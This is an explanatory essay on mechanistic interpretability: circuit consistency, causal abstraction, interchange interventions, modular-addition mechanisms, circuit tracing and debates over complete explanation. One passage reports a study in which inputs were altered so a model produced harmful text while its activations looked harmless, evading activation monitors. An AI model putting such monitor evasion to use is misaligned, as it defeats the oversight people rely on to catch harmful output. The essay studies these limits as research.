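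Two circuits can have different connections and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models continue repeated sequences made of common or rare tokens. They extracted 75 circuits, and those from different token-frequency bands had different connections. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

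This weakens the argument from low overlap in Wu and colleagues' study, but it does not refute their conclusion, because changing the sentence pattern may matter more than changing how common the words are. It is a weaker objection to Rai and colleagues' study, which tested whether circuits work on new prompts. Most failures in that study were in one direction only, which could mean that the mechanism for one version includes the mechanism for the other. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

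Some circuits work across a wide range of inputs, with exceptions that researchers can name. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that works for new words, other sentence patterns and most changes to the original pattern, but not when an adverb comes before the verb. A claim about this circuit can therefore have a definite exclusive clause. Consistent circuits may also help predict a model's performance. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) finds that models which use a consistent circuit across parts of a task tend to generalize better, for example to longer problems.

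### Requirements for the parts and the whole

If claims about components have so many conditions, it is unclear when they together explain the whole network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a formal standard based on category theory, the mathematics of how structures map onto one another. The paper represents a network as a diagram of parts and connections, together with the function that each part computes. An explanation assigns a description to each part and must satisfy two conditions.

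The description that a part gets from its place in the diagram must agree with the description we would give after studying what the part does. This rules out labels that nobody has checked against a part's behaviour. We must also be able to reconstruct the part's function from its description, to within a chosen tolerance ε:

d(f, f*) ≤ ε,

where f is the part's actual function, f* is the one reconstructed from the description, and d measures how far apart they are. This rules out "it computes some function", which is true of every part. We can then work out the behaviour of the whole by connecting the reconstructed parts as the diagram shows. The diagram thus supplies the rule of combination that Cartwright thought was so often missing.

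Many explanations may pass, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They also let researchers divide a network into new parts, which need not be heads or layers, if this shortens the description without changing what the network computes.

Gauderis and colleagues argue that reconstructing every part recovers the behaviour of the whole, which is right if each reconstruction is exact. But if ten successive steps each multiply a number by 2 per cent too much, the result is about 22 per cent too high, and in a chaotic process a tiny error can ruin the prediction. We therefore have to set a tolerance for the whole and check that the combined errors of the parts stay within it.

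The result also depends on the inputs over which we compare f and f*. For a backup head, the description "This head adds almost nothing" may pass if we use only the test sentences, but it fails once we disable the name movers. The description "This head copies the name if nothing earlier has done so" could pass in both cases, and it would predict the self-repair. Gauderis and colleagues allow for this by letting researchers include interventions in the comparison.

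Gauderis and colleagues mainly propose a theory of how to divide networks into parts, and they leave describing and testing those parts to other work. They accept that an explanation's simplicity depends partly on who has to understand it.

### Whether mechanisms are the right thing to look for

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, criticizes what it calls the causal-mechanistic paradigm. This is the belief that we can divide an AI system into causal parts and reconstruct precise explanations of its behaviour from them. *MoSSAIC* argues that people who rely on this belief for safety assume both that the structures researchers find will stay much the same as AI systems advance and that those structures are a reliable basis for claims about safety.

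The critics cite self-repair as evidence that a network can produce the same behaviour in many ways. They report that in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, self-repair typically restored about 70 per cent of the original output. They also cite a 2024 study by Bailey and colleagues, who altered inputs so that a model produced harmful text while its activations looked harmless. Monitors that read the activations then detected almost none of the harmful text. If many different activations can produce the same behaviour, we may learn little about what a network will do next from a description of one set of them.

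Makou and colleagues give the best answer to the argument from self-repair, although they were not writing about the critique. They found that different sets of connections can carry out the same computation, so a change in the connections does not imply a change in the mechanism. Biologists already accept this about the molecules in a gene circuit. Rushing and Nanda also help answer the argument, because they explained part of self-repair by examining causes inside the network, which is the method the critique attacks.

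Makou and colleagues studied only simple copying, with a smaller test on verb agreement, in models with at most 1.4 billion weights. They did not look for differences at individual token positions or between features inside a component. Their result also does little to help against Bailey and colleagues' attacks. Even if the harmful text always comes from one mechanism, a monitor that recognizes only some of its realizations will miss the others. A general description of the mechanism could be true in every case without specifying which activations the monitor should detect.

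## Measuring how closely an explanation fits a network

If many different activations can realize the same mechanism, testing a claim about that mechanism requires a rule that translates activations into the mechanism's steps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines when such a translation succeeds and how to score one that succeeds only partly.

### Exact and approximate abstraction

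The theory compares two causal models, where a causal model is a list of variables with a rule for working out each one from the others. The low-level model, L, is the network, and its variables are the inputs, activations and outputs. The high-level model, H, is the explanation, which normally has far fewer variables. One translation, τ, turns states of the network into states of the explanation. Another, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the explanation. The explanation fits exactly if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

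τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i).

In other words, we get the same answer whether we change an activation, run the network and translate the result, or make the corresponding change in the explanation and run that. Geiger and colleagues call H a constructive abstraction of L if each variable in H also has its own group of variables in L and the groups don't overlap. The translation can ignore any variables in L outside these groups.

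An explanation that fits exactly can therefore leave out most of what happens in a network and still be true of it, contrary to Rudin's argument. But few explanations of trained networks fit exactly, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. We have to choose how to measure the difference between the two results, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the differences into one number. An explanation that scores better than some cutoff counts as an approximate abstraction.

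These choices matter in an example from Geiger and colleagues. Suppose we explain a system that adds whole numbers with a model that adds only multiples of ten, and we translate by rounding down to a multiple of ten. For 36 and 59, the model gives 30 + 50 = 80, but the true sum of 95 rounds down to 90. The model is 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, and it is exactly right otherwise. Its average error is therefore 4.5, its largest error is 10, and it is right 55 per cent of the time. Geiger and colleagues think the best measure depends on the situation. For safety, for example, people may need a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs but not for others.

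### Swapping a sum between two runs

Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly, and we think it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. Stanford AI Lab uses this example to explain interchange interventions, which replace part of a network's state with its state on another input. If we think a particular unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, we can test this in three steps:

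1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6, and the unit should hold 3.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the unit's activation, which should stand for 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but set the unit to the recorded activation.

If we are right, the output will now be 9 + 3 = 12. An explanation's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the output the explanation predicts. An explanation can score low even if the network adds every set of three numbers correctly, because the network may not add them the way we think.

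A single swap can be uninformative. The table shows what we would see if the unit held the sum of a different pair and the network then added the remaining number.

| What the unit holds | (1, 2, 3), with the unit from (4, 5, 6) | (1, 3, 5), with the unit from (4, 5, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First + second | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Second + third | 11 + 1 = 12 | 11 + 1 = 12 |
| First + third | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |

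The first swap gives 12 in every case, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than the corresponding number in (1, 2, 3). The second swap, which Stanford AI Lab uses, distinguishes the three possibilities. If we choose all the inputs at random from 0 to 9, a unit that holds the sum of the last two numbers will pass as the sum of the first two in only 6.7 per cent of swaps, but it would pass every time if we used only swaps that raise all three numbers equally.

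Researchers can rarely try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a small network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes and four positions there are only 81 inputs, but there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to run one input while taking each of the two intermediate results from a run on any input. In a larger network, researchers have to compute the score from a sample of swaps.

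The sum can also be spread over several units. Write S for the sum of the first two numbers and w for the third, and suppose that two units hold p = S + w and q = S − w. Neither unit holds S, but S is half of p + q. To swap S alone, we take S = 9 from the run on (4, 5, 6), keep w = 3 from the run on (1, 2, 3), and convert back to p = 12 and q = 6. If the network outputs p, it gives 12, as before. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to such cases because researchers often find that a network spreads a quantity over many units.

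### A formula for addition on a circle

Modular addition is a common test of whether researchers can explain a whole network. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums return to 0 after 112, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized those pairs and learned to answer nearly all the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs.

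Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. They proposed that when it adds a and b, its score for a possible answer c is approximately

Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52,

where each αₖ is a constant. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single cosine would hardly separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, for instance, an answer that is 8 too high gets 0.998. But the other four cosines are not all close to 1 for that answer. If the five constants were equal to 1, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4. According to a theorem in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the number of cosines a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, if it picks them at random.

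The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's scores with the formula's and measured the loss, which falls as the right answers receive more probability. On pairs the network had not trained on, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula is slightly better at modular addition than the network it describes.

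This is good evidence that the formula explains why the network gets its sums right, but the formula can't explain every detail of the scores. It depends only on a + b − c, so it implies that the network is equally confident about every pair of numbers. If the network is more confident about 3 + 4 than about 50 + 60, the reason must lie in the other 5 per cent.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) later applied the same formula to a transformer that multiplies by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network's scores follow a sum of cosines as before, with the exponents in place of the numbers.

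### A better fit from the wrong mechanism

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the network. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this work described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs without explaining how the layer turns one into the other.

Yip and colleagues studied transformers that always pay equal attention to both numbers. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had found that such networks use a different method, which they named "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock" method that Nanda and colleagues had described. A pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. The average lies in the right direction, but it is closer to the centre when the numbers are further apart, and exactly at the centre when they are opposite each other. For a single frequency, with k now standing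 for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods predict these scores:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

Yip and colleagues explained how the MLP layer computes the scores from the average. Each unit in effect contributes a rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve. That area is exactly (2/3)cos(k(a + b − c)) multiplied by the factor for the distance between the numbers.

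When they compared the two formulas with the scores of a pizza network, however, the clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variance and the pizza formula for only 86 per cent. They traced the difference to a weaker signal. Besides its main frequency, each unit usually responds a little to twice that frequency, which adds a multiple of

−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)).

This extra term helps the right answer most when the two numbers are opposite each other and the pizza term is zero. The sum of the two terms depends less on the distance between the numbers, so it looks more like the clock formula. In the part of the units' output that carries out the pizza method, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula 85 per cent.

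Choosing between the formulas by their fit to the total scores would therefore have led to the wrong mechanism. This resembles Cartwright's case of two forces acting on one body, where neither force law gives the total force. But here researchers can measure the two parts separately, and each part has its own formula. The pizza formula is true of one part even though another formula describes the total better.

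The explanation also has exceptions. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the split between training and test pairs. In 100 of them, every unit's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as the explanation requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched units out of 512. So "Networks trained in this way add by approximating an area" is a hedged law, even though researchers wrote the training procedure.

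### Error terms in circuit tracing

No one has a formula like this for the scores of a large language model. When Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used features from a second model that approximates its MLP layers. For each prompt, they added an error term at each layer and token to make up the difference. If one number in a layer's output is 10 and the features contribute 8, the error term adds 2.

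With these corrections, the imitation gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. The agreement is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would produce it whatever the features were. The push of the wind on Neurath's banknote is similar if we calculate it by subtracting gravity from the total force. One difference is that we know the missing 2 is real, since Claude's layer did output 10. We don't know how the layer computed it, though. In the resulting diagrams, arrows lead from the error terms to later features and to the output, but no arrows lead into the error terms.

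Ameisen and colleagues therefore report how much of the influence on an output comes through features and how much through error terms. They also tested the imitation without error terms. For a small 18-layer research model, their best imitation chose the same next token as the original about half the time. Interventions are a further but imperfect check, because the error terms stay at their original values when researchers change a feature, while the part of the real computation that the imitation misses might change too.

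### From an explanation to a guarantee

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test, using an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. We could prove this without any explanation by running the network on every input, but the number of inputs soon becomes too large. An explanation can shorten the proof by covering many inputs at once. They tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

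They also found that small unexplained errors quickly weaken a guarantee. Suppose a network's score has 100 parts, and our explanation gets each part wrong by 0.01. If the errors are randomly too high or too low, they mostly cancel, and the total is off by about 0.1. But a proof that doesn't describe the pattern of errors has to allow for all of them going the same way, which would put the total off by 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost certainly give it, but this proof can't show that it will.

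Yip and colleagues ran into this problem with the rectangles when they tried to bound the error in the area without checking every input. For the four frequencies in their main network, the real error was between 3 and 5 per cent, but the best bounds they could prove were between 48 and 70 per cent. Their proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere. It also ignores that too much area in one place partly cancels too little in the next. They could see this cancellation in the network but had no efficient way to calculate it.

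A guaranteed error bound of 70 per cent still shows that the explanation captures something about the network, since a bound of 100 per cent or more would be useless. But it is a poor estimate of how well the explanation fits. Researchers who only want to know what the network usually does can measure the error directly on a sample, where it is 3 to 5 per cent. They need a proof only to exclude rare failures that a sample might miss.

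Proofs are easier for idealized networks than for real ones. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs idealized networks from cosine and square waves and proves that they almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. This shows that the method can work, but we would still have to bound the error for a real network of 512 units.

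### When several explanations pass

An explanation can also pass every swap and still be misleading. For example, a network might add three numbers by copying them, in order, into its middle layer as h₁, h₂ and h₃, then outputting h₁ + h₂ + h₃.

We can now test the claim that the middle layer holds the sum of the first two numbers. We describe the layer by h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂ and h₃, which together contain the same information as the three units. For (1, 2, 3), these are 3, −1 and 3. If we replace the first with 9, its value for (4, 5, 6), and convert back, the units become 4, 5 and 3, and the network outputs 12, as predicted. Every other swap also works, so the explanation scores 100 per cent. By the same argument, the claim that the layer holds the sum of the last two numbers also scores 100 per cent.

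If these are claims about what the output depends on, both are true and they don't conflict. The output depends on the sum of the first two numbers together with the third, and also on the first number together with the sum of the other two. If they are claims about which numbers the network adds first, they conflict, and both are false because the network adds all three in one step.

In an earlier 2025 study, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations that met the usual standards. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result the same year. Under fairly mild assumptions, we can translate almost any network into almost any algorithm if the translation can be as complicated as we like. They tested this on language models with random weights, which could not complete "gave an apple to" with the right name. With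 a flexible enough translation, an algorithm for the task still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Here the translation has learned to do the task, and the network only has to keep different inputs distinguishable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a famous neuroscience experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs, because it tested so many spots that some matched by chance. To produce a similar effect, Méloux and colleagues set the weights of BERT, a language model, at random and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could tell positive sentences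 from negative ones better than chance.

A network with random weights presumably still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, and the classifier can learn which words are favourable. The classifier's success therefore doesn't mean that the network understands film reviews. The activations carry information about the reviewer's opinion, but the network doesn't work that opinion out. Many published claims about trained networks rest on the same kind of evidence.

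### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to apply the same method to a copy of the network with random weights and measure how much better it does on the real network. Méloux and colleagues found that this comparison removed some false discoveries made with classifiers and greatly reduced many of the remaining effects. They call this test a very low bar. It would not help with the network that copies its inputs, because two explanations fit that network equally well.

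They trace most of the problems to questions that the available evidence cannot settle. They propose that researchers make each question precise by specifying three things in advance: what the explanation should be able to predict, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure its errors. A question is identifiable if only one explanation then does best, apart from differences researchers have agreed to ignore. "How much does the output change if we disable this unit?" has one answer, but "Is this unit where the network does the task?" may have more than one, because a second pathway might do the task just as well. Circuits containing either pathway alone could then pass the usual tests.

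Asking for more predictions can let us answer a question that we couldn't answer before. If the middle layer of our network added the first two numbers and kept only their sum, it would be in the same state for (1, 5, 3) as for (3, 3, 3). But its units hold different numbers in the two cases, so we can reject the claim that it keeps only the sum without doing any swaps.

Restricting the translation also helps, and it directly addresses the result Sutter and colleagues proved. Many researchers allow only rotations, which describe the same activations along different axes. But the right restriction depends on how networks store information, which is part of what researchers are trying to find out. A restriction also may not be enough, because the copying network's translation is already a rotation apart from a change of scale.

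Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how uncertain they are about an explanation, as doctors do for the effects of a drug. If several explanations fit about equally well, the report should include all of them. Like Williams and colleagues, they think the best explanation depends on its purpose, but they add that once researchers have fixed the question, which explanation answers it best is an objective matter. This seems right, and it removes much of the apparent conflict between rival explanations. But it leaves open how much of a network researchers should try to explain.

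### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should not expect to explain large networks by taking them apart. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour depends on many small interactions. A model that fills a terabyte of storage may have no accurate explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also point out that more than a decade of work has produced few practical results. They prefer to start from patterns in the activity of the whole network and use those to monitor and control it.

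Their comparison is a good reason to doubt that anyone will write a short formula for all of a language model's outputs, but a weaker reason to doubt explanations of particular abilities. Meteorologists can't explain every detail of the weather, but they can explain why air cools as it rises. Researchers can also stop a network, change one activation and run it again, which nobody can do with the weather.

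Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a more moderate conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from 2025. Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, was a co-author. The team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. But sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than simple classifiers trained on the activations. The team now prefers to start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task where progress can be measured, and use the simplest method that works.

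This approach avoids some of the difficulties with rival explanations, because we can check whether a detector catches harmful requests without knowing which account of the network is true. But good results on today's requests don't guarantee good results on new ones, and without knowing why the detector works, we can't easily tell when it will stop working.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes this kind of argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, another 2025 post. He thinks that if researchers understand how a network works, their conclusions are more likely to hold in untested situations. He also thinks they can measure progress towards full understanding by checking whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a task.

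His main evidence comes from models that he and his colleagues at OpenAI trained to be easier to explain. They forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a simple task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. In one task, the model has to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Early units detect the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the text. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

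These results count against the idea that language models can never have simple, nearly complete explanations, at least for small tasks in small models. They don't show that the models people use have such explanations. OpenAI's sparse models take far more compute to train than ordinary ones of similar ability, and an ordinary model may do the same task in a more tangled way. The test for sufficiency can also miss another pathway that the full model uses, because the averaging may switch it off. Checking that the circuit is necessary helps, since a second pathway could keep the model working after researchers remove the circuit.

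How much the unexplained part matters depends on the explanation's purpose. An explanation of why a network can add loses little if it leaves out five per cent of the variance. The gap matters more to someone who wants to be sure that a language model will never help with an attack, because a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations could lie entirely within the unexplained part and barely affect any average score. Hendrycks and Hiscott could say that this makes complete explanation hopeless as a safety measure, and Gao that it makes partial explanation inadequate. Both could be right, in which case people would need some protection that doesn't depend on explaining the model.
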